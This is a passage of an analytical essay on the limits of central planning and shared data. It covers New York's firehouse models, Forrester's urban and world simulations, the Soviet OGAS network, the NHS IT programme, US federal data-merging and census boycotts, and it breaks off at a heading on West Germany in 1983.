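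The decision to compare poor districts only with one another is hard to defend. It determined who would bear the cuts, which more local knowledge would not have settled. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that some considerations behind the closings were "overtly political". They also report that the analysts knew fires peaked in the evening while the number of companies on duty stayed constant, but the firefighters' union defeated every plan to change this. When the union and the affected neighbourhoods challenged the closings in court, the city's analysis helped defeat the challenge. The models may have done more harm by making local objections easier to overrule than by missing local knowledge.

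### When central knowledge is enough

On 11 September 2001, more than 200 fire companies, about half of the city's total, went to the World Trade Center. The fire department used RAND's old relocation program, together with its chiefs' judgement, to move several dozen other companies into the areas left without cover. The task suited a computer because one engine company can usually replace another, and dispatchers can quickly see which districts are empty.

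A central office tends to know enough when the things it manages are alike and someone can easily check the results. A pension office that pays everyone over a certain age the same amount needs only a date of birth and a bank account, and pensioners soon complain if the money doesn't arrive. Child protection is much harder, since families differ and the worst harm may stay hidden for years. In the spruce forests, the trees were much alike, but the foresters had to wait most of a century to discover their mistake.

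Scott allows for some of this, noting that a ship's captain can cross the open sea using general rules of navigation but hands over to a local pilot near the harbour. He also says he opposes only planning that shuts out local knowledge. But his main cases are disasters, including Soviet collectivisation and forced resettlement into villages in Tanzania, so they can't show how often central planning fails. They better fit the narrower thesis that a central plan is most dangerous when it treats different things as alike, takes years to show results and affects people who have no way to object. Scott names an authoritarian state and a weak civil society among the conditions for the worst disasters.

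A central office can also lose knowledge it once had. When New York closed six more firehouses in 2003, the fire department still used the siting model, but Green and Kolesar found that nobody there understood the old code well enough to restore a feature that weighted response times by the number of incidents. Staff made rough adjustments by hand instead.

The department found a better way to combine the two kinds of knowledge in 2011, according to an article quoted in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* (2017), an online discussion. Facing new budget cuts, it set aside an expensive computer model and used three years of response times to calculate what would happen if each company closed. It then sent the list of candidates for closure to senior chiefs, who removed companies near a large hospital or natural gas tanks. The chiefs' knowledge was not tacit, since they could explain each change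 in a few words, but the response-time data had no field for these reasons.

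## Did computer models of cities and the world improve policy?

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built computer models of a city and then of the whole world. The models became famous, but there is little evidence that they improved any government's decisions. New York's fire chiefs knew about hospitals and gas tanks that the department's data left out, but Forrester thought that missing information was seldom the main problem. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that people know a good deal about the city or company they work in but can't foresee how its parts will affect one another, so their remedies often make things worse. He wanted a computer to work out those effects. His method has been more successful in classrooms, climate workshops and lawsuits over late ships.

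### Stocks, flows and delays

System dynamics is computer simulation of quantities that accumulate, the flows that change them and the feedback between them. Modellers call a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of homes in a city, a stock. The computer updates every stock in small steps of length Δt:

stock(t + Δt) = stock(t) + Δt × (inflow − outflow)

Feedback arises because the flows depend on the stocks, often after a delay. Suppose a city has 900 homes and wants 1,000. It loses 20 a year to demolition, and a new home is ready two years after the housing office orders it. Each January the office orders 20 replacements plus the current shortfall, or fewer than 20 if the city has too many homes. It ignores homes already on order.

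| Year | Homes in January | Ordered | Completed | Demolished | Homes in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 900 |
| 2 | 900 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 900 |
| 3 | 900 | 120 | 120 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 20 | 120 | 20 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 0 | 120 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 7 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1,180 |

The city ends up with 200 homes too many, although the office never tried to build more homes than it thought the city lacked. The office then orders nothing for years, starts again too late, and lets the stock fall to 960. If it had counted the homes on order, it would have ordered the extra 100 once and stopped at 1,000. Forrester explained waves of hiring and layoffs in companies in much the same way. As Hayes (2012) describes it, managers responded too late or too vigorously to changes in sales.

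### Forrester's model of a city

John Collins, who had just stepped down as mayor of Boston, became a professor at MIT in February 1968 and moved into the office next to Forrester's. Their conversations led to *Urban Dynamics* (1969). Forrester (1970) says in *Social Systems Analysis* that he gathered information for the model in several weeks of discussions with men who knew cities intimately.

The model has nine main stocks, three each for businesses, homes and people. Businesses start out new, then mature and later decline. As homes built for managers age, they pass to workers and then to the "underemployed", a group that includes the unemployed and people in unskilled or marginal jobs. People change class and move in or out of the city at rates that depend on jobs, housing, taxes and public spending.

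The Harvard Crimson (1971) described a 250-year simulation of a city. The city grows for about a century until it has filled its land. New construction then drops sharply, and jobs become scarcer as businesses age. Ageing houses get cheaper and attract poor people from elsewhere, so the city stagnates for a long time with too many people for its jobs.

Forrester simulated the effects of four remedies over 50 years. Job creation mostly drew in more of the underemployed. So did a training scheme, which he assumed would reach 5% of them each year, cost the city nothing and never fail. With federal aid, the number of underemployed rose by 8% and their ratio to available jobs by 9%. Low-cost housing did the most damage. The new homes took land that employers could have used and attracted people who needed jobs, and the resulting taxes discouraged business further. Forrester concluded that declining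 cities had too much cheap housing and should clear some of it to make room for employers.

This result depends heavily on how the model treats migration. In the model, people keep arriving until the city is no more attractive than elsewhere, so newcomers eventually cancel out almost any local improvement. That is a reasonable warning to one city acting alone, but if every city built housing at once, poor families would have much less reason to move. Forrester partly accepted this, writing that urban programmes could succeed only by raising the quality of life in the whole country. The model also counts newcomers as a burden on the city without counting what they gain by moving.

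*Urban Dynamics* also leaves out the suburbs, although many of the jobs and taxpayers that American cities were losing had gone there. As *A Systemic Shift* points out, it gives no published evidence for its assumptions. For example, it simply states that housing for the underemployed normally lasts 50 years, which implies demolishing about 2% of it every year.

Other researchers could at least change the model's assumptions and run it again. Rider (1972) did this at RAND, which was also building New York's fire models, and tried a range of values in *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*. Demolishing slums and restricting new housing drove poor people out in the model, as Forrester had found. But these policies had little effect on the number of jobs or people's chances of moving up, the benefits that were supposed to justify them.

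### The trial in Lowell

In October 1972 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave Forrester's group about $210,000 to test and extend the model. Part of the work concerned Lowell, Massachusetts, an old textile city with persistent unemployment of 12%. Alfeld's *Urban dynamics* gives the fullest account of the trial, but he directed MIT's urban programme and so had an interest in the trial's success.

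HUD appointed an advisory committee that included some of the model's harshest critics. They wanted published data behind each relationship. The MIT team asked them to propose better hypotheses, and HUD replied that if the committee left a weak hypothesis uncorrected, "this isn't evidence that the hypothesis should stand". HUD was right, but the committee members couldn't easily run the model themselves on the mainframes of the time, so they had little chance to find out which assumptions mattered.

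Lowell's politicians were more enthusiastic. The city gave firms incentives to refurbish old buildings and enforced its housing code more strictly. When a defence company left a new factory empty, the school board used it rent-free for a year. The board then refused to buy it at a bargain price, arguing that the city needed the site for jobs. Six months later Wang Industries bought the building and brought 1,000 jobs. Alfeld presents this as a success for urban dynamics, and it may have been, but the school board could have made the same decision without a simulation. Alfeld also concedes that nobody could separate the model's influence from everything else affecting Lowell.

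The demolition advice was poorly received there. A few months before the grant, protests had led councillors to reject a plan to clear slum housing for a highway and commercial buildings. Some HUD staff were also uneasy about demolishing homes whose residents were mostly people of color. HUD did not extend the contract.

Alfeld later applied the theory in Concord, a wealthy town near Boston, where he used small models to show residents that they would have to give something up to stop growth. The town bought land and limited its utilities, and its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500 between 1970 and 1990. The price of a typical three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to over $300,000. Residents got the policy they wanted, largely at the expense of people who wanted to move in. In nearby Marlborough, Alfeld became planning director and won support for a renewal plan without mentioning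 the model.

A subsidiary of the conglomerate ITT used such models for nearly a decade while building Palm Coast, a new town in Florida. The models helped its planners argue against selling too many homes to retirees. ITT also used them to persuade state officials that it didn't need to build all the required affordable housing at the start. Work on the models tended to pause once the company had its permits.

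### The Limits to Growth

In 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal international group concerned with social and environmental problems. According to Hayes, he sketched a model of the world on the flight home and had a working prototype within weeks. He published it in *World Dynamics* (1971). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT then built a larger model, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

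World3 has five sectors: population, industrial and service capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources, and persistent pollution. In its standard run, industry grows until resources become harder to extract. Extraction then takes a growing share of capital, and too little remains to replace worn-out factories. Farming depends on industrial products such as fertiliser, so food output also falls, and eventually deaths rise. Population and industry overshoot because people respond to the limits only after a delay, much as they do with the housing stock in the table.

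| Run | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Past trends and policies continue | Scarce resources cause a collapse |
| Doubled resources | Twice the initial stock of resources | Growth lasts longer, then pollution causes a collapse |
| Combined technologies | Ample resources, pollution controls, higher crop yields and effective birth control | The decline still comes before 2100 |
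| Stabilised world | These technologies, with limits on population from 1975 and on industrial capital from 1990 | No collapse |
| Delayed stabilisation | Similar policies, starting in 2000 | Too late to sustain the result |

Doubling the resources makes surprisingly little difference while consumption grows exponentially. If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts:

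ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r years

World3 started with enough nonrenewable resources to last about 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, that supply lasts about 60 years, and doubling it extends this to only 76 years.

The book did not predict that oil would run out by 1992, though critics later mocked it for doing so. One table showed that if consumption kept growing, known oil reserves would last 20 years, or 50 years if the true reserves were five times as large.

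The modellers also say that they weren't forecasting. Lane (2019) defends this view in *New truths begin as heresies*, arguing that they offered insight into how policies work, which people easily mistook for prediction. This is only partly fair, because the 1972 book made a conditional forecast when it called a sudden decline "the most probable result" if existing trends continued. The forecast was also vague, since growth could end at any time "within the next one hundred years".

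The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, is easier to check. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reports that in the book's basic scenario food output per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 in the same scenario. In reality, food output per person kept rising, and industrial output per person also rose after 2010, despite a drop during the pandemic.

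### Data, technology and size

The economist William Nordhaus had already attacked Forrester's world model in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He complained that none of its relationships came from real data or empirical studies, and plotted birth rates against income in several countries to show that Forrester had the connection wrong. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had compared a single equation, with everything else held constant, to countries that also differed in other ways. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as they do in reality.

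Ugo Bardi, a chemist who sides with the modellers, describes this exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Forrester seems right about the birth rates, but his reply shows only that the model could reproduce a familiar pattern. Many models that predict quite different futures could do the same.

The modellers were careless with some of their numbers. *Beyond the Limits* proposed a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person a year. It said this was about South Korea's level and could provide the material comforts of Europe. Nordhaus pointed out that South Korea's output per person was $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained that the $350 meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that the figure was still too low by a factor of 11.

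The more important dispute was about technology. Nordhaus used a growth model in which labour accounts for 60% of output, capital for 20%, and natural resources and land for 10% each. If land is fixed and capital grows in line with output, then:

0.8 × growth in output per person = technical progress − 0.2 × population growth − 0.1 × yearly fall in resource use

With population growing by 1% a year and resource use falling by 1%, living standards rise as long as technical progress exceeds 0.3% a year, which is a low threshold. But this assumes that each input's share of output stays constant, which happens only if people can readily replace resources with labour, capital or better methods. If they can't, the share of resources rises as resources get scarcer. If it reached 50%, with labour's share down to 20%, technical progress would have to exceed 1.1% a year. The dispute is therefore largely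 about how easily people can find substitutes, which modellers can only assume in a simulation.

In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex similarly found that steady improvements of 1% or 2% a year in resource use, pollution control and farming could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Christopher Freeman, an economist in the group, summed up the original results as "Malthus in, Malthus out". The Meadows team replied in the same book that new technology takes time, costs money and creates problems of its own. This is true, but it doesn't follow that technology must improve too slowly to prevent collapse.

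*The World Model Controversy* (2005) concludes that the two sides differed over principles and values as well as facts, which helps explain why the argument has lasted so long. In the 1970s, Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* took a middle position, accepting that no trend can continue forever but denying that physical limits would stop economic growth within any period relevant to policy. Freezing the world's industrial capital was also impractical, because nobody had the authority to do it.

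In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), the planning scholar Douglass Lee mainly criticized the computer models that American cities had commissioned in the 1960s. He argued that they tried to cover too much, needed huge amounts of data, cost too much, and still gave results too coarse for most decisions. San Francisco spent $500,000 on a housing model and then largely abandoned it because it was too expensive to use. Lee advised planners to start with a particular problem and build the simplest model that would help. *Models in planning* (Batty, 2001) attributes the early enthusiasm for models as much to computers that could handle large data sets as to any better understanding of cities.

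Lee's requiem was premature for some kinds of model. Transport planners kept using large ones, partly because American law came to require forecasts of traffic and emissions. These planners had a routine question to answer and could check some of their results against traffic counts. Urban dynamics didn't answer the routine questions of city government, and Alfeld admits that it couldn't tell an official which street to repave or whether to grant a zoning exception. He later advised modellers to "emphasize answers, not models", which is close to Lee's advice.

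### Comparisons with later data

Several researchers have compared World3's runs with what happened after 1972. Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run better than the technology or stabilised runs. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with more recent data and the 2004 version of the model. This time the stabilised run fitted worst, and the closest fits were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline.

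These results fall far short of proving the model right, though they are often presented as proof. Most of the runs look alike until about 2020, because population and industry are still growing in all of them. A good fit to the growth years is therefore little evidence of whether a collapse will follow. Some crucial quantities are also hard to observe. Nobody knows the total stock of usable resources, and Herrington had to use stand-ins for pollution, such as carbon dioxide.

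Arjuna Nebel and colleagues went further in 2023 by adjusting the model's parameters to fit the recent data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. This shows that the collapse doesn't depend on the exact numbers chosen in 1972, but it doesn't test the model's structure, which Nebel and colleagues kept. In their version, the decline starts within about a decade, so data from the mid-2030s should test the model much better than data from the last fifty years have.

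### Why the method lasted as a teaching tool

The game designer Will Wright read *Urban Dynamics* while looking for a way to make a toy city behave like a real one, and Bunk traces *SimCity* partly to that book. The assumptions that troubled HUD hardly matter in a game, where players learn that housing, taxes and jobs affect one another and errors in the model don't harm real residents.

En-ROADS, a climate simulator from MIT and the non-profit Climate Interactive, has the same advantage and a more serious purpose. Users move sliders for policies such as a carbon price, support for nuclear power or a limit on deforestation, and within about a second the program recalculates emissions and the temperature in 2100. Many people are surprised by how little some favourite policies achieve alone. Cheap nuclear power, for example, replaces some wind and solar power as well as coal, so emissions fall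 by less than they would if it replaced only coal.

In a typical workshop, participants play governments, companies or campaigners and negotiate a package of measures. Their first attempt usually falls short of the target, so they have to bargain again. The simulator is useful here because each side can test its own proposal without first agreeing with the others. An older program from the same group, C-ROADS, adds up countries' pledges, and American climate negotiators used it to check whether the current offers came close to meeting the agreed temperature limit.

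There is decent evidence that people learn from these exercises. Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed 2,042 participants in a role-play based on C-ROADS, and reported in 2018 that participants knew more about climate change afterwards and felt more urgency about it. But participants answered straight after the session, so the survey couldn't measure whether anyone later voted or governed differently.

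En-ROADS also has a firmer basis than *Urban Dynamics* because part of it is physics. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air as long as emissions exceed removals. The responses of firms and consumers are less certain. Because the program models the world as a whole, a finance minister can't use it to decide what tax rate to set or which households to compensate. Those decisions would require a national model and figures that could withstand a challenge from the people who have to pay.

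System dynamics has met that standard in some commercial disputes. Richardson (2013) lists the Channel Tunnel and a claim by the shipbuilder Litton against the US Navy. Litton's consultants simulated its shipyard with and without the Navy's design changes to estimate how much extra work and knock-on delay the changes had caused. The Navy settled in 1978 for $447 million. The consultants had one question to answer and years of the yard's records to check the model against.

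## Why do government departments resist shared information systems?

Litton's consultants could use years of shipyard records because the company that owned the records wanted to win its case. A government department often has good reason to keep its records to itself. The Soviet finance minister helped stop a national computer network in 1970, and many English hospitals never adopted the shared patient record systems that ministers bought for them in the 2000s. Such resistance can end a useful project, but planners and suppliers can also use it as an excuse when their systems don't work.

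### What a department stands to lose

Keeping data to itself helps a ministry win its budget. If it alone knows how many machines its factories have, it can ask for more than they need, and the finance ministry will struggle to prove that the request is too high. The ministry's officials also gain discretion, because nobody outside can say which factory should have got a new lathe, and they are protected from scrutiny when a plan fails. A shared system would give much of this advantage to whoever ran it.

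One department can lose from a shared system even if the government as a whole gains. Suppose the system would save each of ten departments £10 million a year, but would also reduce one department's influence, a loss its head values at £15 million. The net gain is still £85 million, yet that head will oppose the system. The other departments could offer the missing £5 million, but the head can hardly ask to be compensated for losing the ability to hide spare capacity, and is more likely to object on grounds of cost, security or technical standards.

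A shared information system is less likely to be approved when more departments have to agree to it. If ten departments decide independently and each is 90% likely to consent, the chance that all ten consent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A department can also stall the project without refusing outright, by asking for another study or a longer trial until the project's sponsor moves on.

Some of the objections are sound. People may report their income more honestly to a tax office that promises confidentiality, and its officials will take the blame if another department leaks the returns. Two departments may also define "income" differently, so merging their files creates errors. But a department protecting its own power makes much the same arguments as one with honest worries, and its later actions help outsiders tell which it is. If a department rejects a shared system as too expensive and then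 buys a similar one for itself, cost was probably not its main objection.

According to *Secret Leviathan*, Soviet government departments were as closed to each other as the state was to the public. Estonia had an easier starting point, and its X-Road system later avoided part of the conflict by leaving each database with the body that runs it.

### From Kitov's letters to the Politburo

Anatoly Kitov, a lieutenant colonel who ran the defence ministry's first computing centre, wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in January 1959 to recommend computers for economic planning. Khrushchev apparently never read the letter, according to *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024). But Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the country, liked it, and a resolution to speed up computer production followed that November.

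Kitov had already sent a second, bolder letter in the autumn. Historian Slava Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* describes the plan as a network of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime. In peacetime the military would not have enough work for the centres, so their spare capacity could be used to solve economic problems. This would have saved money, but the military did not want civilian work on its machines. The defence ministry intercepted the letter, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership.

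Kitov got a friendly answer when he asked for more computers in his first letter, but his second letter, in which he asked a ministry to share its computers, ended his military career. This fits well with the explanation that departments resist sharing to keep control of their own resources, although Kitov also used the second letter to criticise the ministry to its superiors, which would have angered most employers.

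In 1962 Kitov began working with Viktor Glushkov, whose plan for the civilian economy became OGAS. About 20,000 local centres, many of them in factories, would record production and other data and send it to regional centres, of which the early version had about 100. The regional centres would check the data and pass it on to a main centre in Moscow. Authorised users could also consult the central database directly. Glushkov wanted to replace cash with electronic receipts. He also wanted the state to keep a dossier on every worker (Mamali 2017, *Benjamin Peters, How Not to Network a Nation*).

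Under this plan, an official in Moscow could have looked up a factory's stocks without going through the ministry that ran it. The ministries opposed the plan, as did the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* attributes both agencies' opposition to a fear of losing influence. The statistical administration collected the country's economic figures, so the network could make it either much more powerful or nearly redundant, depending on who ran the network. Its head, Vladimir Starovsky, objected in 1964 that the project was too complicated and expensive. Glushkov's supporters later split the computer network and the management system into separate projects to get round the resistance.

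When Glushkov reached the Politburo meeting on 1 October 1970, Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were absent, though both had promised their support. According to Reynolds (2017), in *The Soviet web*, their absence emboldened the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, to push through a counterproposal to install computers at important production sites without linking them. Glushkov also heard a speech about a poultry farm where a machine switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg. Egg production there had risen without a national network.

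The Politburo left the project "neither fully rejected nor approved", according to Benjamin Peters's 2016 book *How Not to Network a Nation*, as quoted by Danny Reviews. Glushkov kept lobbying for it until he died in 1982.

Garbuzov's motive is less certain than most retellings suggest. Peters's book passes on a rumour that Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that he would sink the project if the statistical administration, his ministry's rival, kept control of it. This is plausible, but it is still a rumour, and much of what we know about the meeting comes from Glushkov's own recollections. Santos Junior also mentions speculation that Garbuzov's pressure kept the two leaders away. Kosygin, at least, had a simpler reason, because he was in Cairo for the funeral of the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. (Radynski (2017), in *The Great Accelerator*, sends Brezhnev to the funeral instead.)

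### Cost, hardware and the doubts of reformers

Reynolds reports that OGAS was expected to cost 20 billion roubles, need 300,000 operators and take 30 years to build. Spread evenly, that is about 670 million roubles a year, or roughly 0.2% of Soviet national income in 1970. The state could have afforded this if the estimate was right, but early estimates for big computer projects are seldom right. Radynski reports that Glushkov himself expected the system to cost more than the space and atomic industries combined. The economist Yevsei Liberman proposed a cheaper reform that would judge enterprises partly by their profits, and said it would cost only as much as the paper it was printed on. The leadership adopted a version of it in 1965.

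Liberal economists who supported Liberman also opposed OGAS. Gerovitch's article "InterNyet" (2008) reports that they feared the network would prop up the centralised management they wanted to loosen. They had no ministry to protect, so departmental self-interest can't explain their opposition.

The role of weak hardware is harder to assess. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, dismisses technological backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet military had working networks. He blames "institutional infighting and unregulated competition" instead. But a military network could serve a single organisation with a fairly narrow job. So could the system Glushkov designed to run the Druzhba oil pipeline to Eastern Europe, which Radynski calls one of the largest networks ever created. Connecting thousands of factories that made different things and kept different records would have been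 much harder. A declassified CIA assessment of later Soviet factory systems found that few industrial local networks existed even then.

Peters also contrasts OGAS with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which grew out of cooperation between government, military and universities. The comparison is instructive but gives the Americans too much credit, because ARPANET linked research computers and nobody's budget depended on hiding what was on them. Even so, in 1967 several of the researchers did not want outsiders using their machines. The Pentagon agency that paid for the computers could insist on sharing, but no one in Moscow below the top leadership had similar authority over every ministry.

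The best evidence for the turf explanation is that the ministries bought computers enthusiastically after 1970 but used them to build separate systems. Santos Junior counts 199 centres with automated management systems in 1971 and 1,095 in 1985, none of them linked to the others. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, Gerovitch (2015) compares the ministries to separate fiefdoms with incompatible information systems. Ministries that objected only to the expense or poor quality of Soviet computers would not have bought so many. In its assessment, the CIA expected factory managers to resist closely integrated systems too, because these left "little room for error or obfuscation".

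Computers without a network did little to reduce paperwork. Gerovitch puts the number of documents circulating in the economy at 4 billion a year in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The second figure is hard to believe, since it amounts to about eight documents per citizen per day, but complaints about paperwork were common. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

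The ministries' desire to protect their own control therefore explains much of why nobody connected the computers. But OGAS might not have rescued the economy even if the ministries had given way, because managers who hid spare capacity on paper could have sent the same false figures through the network. Glushkov himself warned that deliberate lies fed into the machine would "multiply and destroy the whole thing".

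### The NHS bought first and consulted later

English hospitals could decline to use the systems the government bought for them under the National Programme for IT, which began with a Downing Street seminar in 2002 and a budget of about £6 billion. *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (Campion-Awwad, Hayton and colleagues, 2014) attributes the programme's failure to haste, an overambitious central design, and a lack of clear direction and project management.

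The health service had tried a more local approach four years earlier. Its 1998 strategy let hospitals own their record systems while the centre set common standards for data. This approach had good precedent. The government had paid 25% to 50% of the cost of family doctors' computer systems if they met certain requirements, and most of that scheme had gone well. Two hospitals, in Burton and the Wirral, had tested electronic records from 1994 to 1997 with overwhelming support from those involved.

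But local projects had also failed. A scheme in seven trusts had saved only £3.3 million by 1995 instead of the expected £10.4 million, and one historian of NHS computing blamed this on too many companies serving too few hospitals. The 1998 strategy lacked a clear business case and measurable targets. Ministers therefore had a reasonable argument for buying centrally, even if they took it much too far.

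The Department of Health divided England into five regions and chose one main supplier for each. It ran the competition in about a year and signed contracts worth billions of pounds around the start of 2004. Hospitals did not sign these contracts, and the doctors and nurses who would use the records had little say in what the department ordered. The department paid suppliers most of their money only once a system was working, which protected taxpayers at first but left the companies with heavy losses when systems were late. Accenture gave up its two regions in 2006, and the department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008.

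Leaving clinicians out made the purchase faster, but they could still block the system later. Hospitals that had not chosen a system could wait, ask for changes or keep what they had. Many were also becoming foundation trusts, which had more legal independence from the department. As a result, the department could not provide the 160 willing trusts it owed its supplier, CSC.

Some doctors may have opposed shared records to protect their professional power. The British Medical Association had campaigned since the 1990s against making patient records too widely accessible, and commissioned the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson to write security principles. Campion-Awwad and colleagues report a suggestion, based on a single interview, that some doctors used confidentiality as cover for self-interest, but conclude that the concern was mostly genuine. Doctors stood to lose control over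 records whether they cared about patients' privacy or their own authority, so we can't infer from their opposition alone which mattered more.

Hospital staff did accept digital X-ray storage, which the same programme delivered through some of the same suppliers. Every hospital trust in England had it by the end of 2007. Surgeons could see an image at once instead of waiting for a film, and they didn't have to change how they wrote notes. Together with the Burton and Wirral trial, this suggests that hospital staff were willing to share information when the system helped them with their own work.

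Poor contracting and sheer scale probably caused most of the programme's problems in England. CSC was late even for trusts that wanted its software, and more cooperation would not have fixed that. Health computing projects were also risky at any size. Campion-Awwad and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% to 80% of healthcare IT projects were failing when the programme began, so another failure needs no special explanation. The programme's distinctive mistake was to rely on one supplier in each region, so that a single supplier's delay held up dozens of hospitals.

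The often-quoted comparison of £9.8 billion in costs with £3.7 billion in benefits exaggerates the shortfall, because the costs cover the whole life of the systems while the benefits run only to March 2012.

The Spine was easier to introduce than the hospital records. It holds basic details that identify each patient and passes messages between separate systems, so a hospital could connect to it and keep its own software. No trust had its own national directory of patients to defend. The Spine also built on the NHS number and a national network, which the 1992 strategy had introduced and the health service had already accepted. Once family doctors and pharmacists relied on the Spine for prescriptions, switching it off would have hurt them as much as the department. Ministers could abandon the programme and keep the Spine because very little of the Spine's usefulness depended on the unfinished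 hospital records.

### The American order to merge federal data

On 20 March 2025, President Donald Trump tried to remove the departments' veto with an executive order on "information silos". The order required agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, data and software, as far as the law allowed. It was also meant to secure access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that hindered data sharing. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud.

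American law had deliberately kept these records apart. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what one agency may disclose to another, and Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns two years later, after the Nixon administration had tried to use them against its enemies. Agencies could still compare files for particular purposes, such as finding people who claimed benefits after taking a job, but a 1988 law requires written agreements for these comparisons. An official who refused a general request for records could therefore be protecting a budget, obeying the law, or both.

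Several senior officials left rather than give way. The Treasury's top career official left in January 2025 after a dispute over its payment system with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team Trump had set up to cut spending. The acting head of the Social Security Administration left in February after a similar dispute over its records. In April the acting head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided to resign after the Treasury agreed to share tax data with immigration enforcement. The administration could then choose replacements who were willing to cooperate. This made resistance inside the agencies much weaker, so most of the opposition came from unions, campaigners and state governments in court.

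| Records | Who wanted them | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | DOGE | A judge restricted access in March 2025; the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June |
| Treasury, Education Department and federal personnel | DOGE | A judge blocked access in March 2025; an appeals court overturned this in August |
| Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | Immigration enforcement | A judge blocked its use in August 2025 for states that had sued, then allowed the sharing of basic details in December |
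| Food aid | The Agriculture Department, from the states | A judge blocked the demand in October 2025 for states that had sued |
| Taxpayers' addresses | Immigration enforcement | A judge halted the sharing in November 2025 |

Most of these were preliminary rulings, which settle what happens while a case continues, but they show a rough pattern. Higher courts were fairly willing to let the president's staff see records inside an agency, while trial judges were more suspicious when the government wanted to use people's data for a purpose other than the one they had supplied it for. By the end of 2025 the courts had slowed the merger but not stopped it.

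The tax case also shows that merging data can yield little. Immigration officials asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched about 47,000 of them, fewer than 4%. The judge found that the IRS had probably broken the law by handing over those addresses.

At least one objection that might have looked like an excuse was justified. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to a court about the Social Security Administration. DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an outside server it had not approved, and the agency could not determine exactly what they had put on it.

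## When do citizens refuse to give the state their data?

People can refuse a census because it depends on them to fill in a form, but they rarely do so en masse. Mass refusal has mostly happened when people suspected a second use for their answers and protest groups already existed to organise them. Fines and reminders usually reduce refusal over time, but they can't make anyone answer truthfully. People have less power when the government already holds their data. The Americans whose Social Security records DOGE obtained, for example, could do little except sue.

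### How a few refusals distort a count

Suppose 10% of a city's residents refuse to take part in a census. Of these, 40% live in shared flats, compared with 8% of everyone else. The true share is 11.2%, but the census finds 8%. In general:

error = share refusing × (average among respondents − average among refusers)

Here the error is 0.1 × (8 − 40), or −3.2 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the city's size, so collecting more forms helps only if they come from the refusers. A random sample of only 1,000 people would typically be wrong by about 1 point if everyone in it answered.

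Officials can fill some gaps from other records. Statistisches Bundesamt's *Volkszählung 1987* (1992), a review by West Germany's federal statistical office of its most disputed census, found that this worked for basic facts such as age and sex, but worked badly for unmarried couples and people in shared flats. The records did not show who lived with whom, and staff sometimes risked counting the same home twice. Even small errors can cost a town money, because each resident it fails to count reduces its grants for years.

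False answers do more damage than missing ones because nobody can tell which answers are false. If 5% of people choose their occupation at random from a list of ten, each occupation receives false answers from about 0.5% of the population. An occupation that employs 0.2% would then appear to employ about 0.7%.

### The Dutch census of 1971

The Dutch statistics office, CBS, planned to process the 1971 census by computer and to put people's names on the forms so that it could correct the answers against the population registers. Around the same time, a government committee proposed giving every resident a number. According to CBS's *Census forms burned in the street*, 25 organisations called for a boycott that January. Many opponents remembered that the German occupiers had used the country's careful registers to find Jews, and one youth group sold yellow stars in protest. The head of CBS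 told a public meeting that the unrest was its own fault, which newspapers thought made things worse.

Accounts of the boycott's size differ enormously. Frohman, a historian of the West German protests, writes that 30% of the Dutch population refused to return their forms (Frohman 2012). CBS reports that it received no data from almost 300,000 people (2.3%), most of whom were not at home, and that only about 23,000 (0.2%) refused. The CBS figure is much more plausible, although the office had reason to play down the protest. Thirty percent would have been nearly four million people, and it is hard to see how CBS could have replaced so many forms from municipal records and still published detailed results.

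A count of refusals leaves out people who lied. People who refused could be fined 500 guilders or imprisoned, and DANS's *The history of the GDPR* reports that a growing number invented their answers instead.

In pilot surveys for the next census, planned for 1981, 26% of people did not respond, and the government dropped the census. According to CBS, most of the non-respondents said they had no interest in surveys, and only 7% cited privacy or misuse of data. That is less than 2% of everyone approached, so the result is weak evidence of a delayed victory for the boycott. CBS did not want another fight either, so the high non-response was partly welcome.

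### West Germany in 1983

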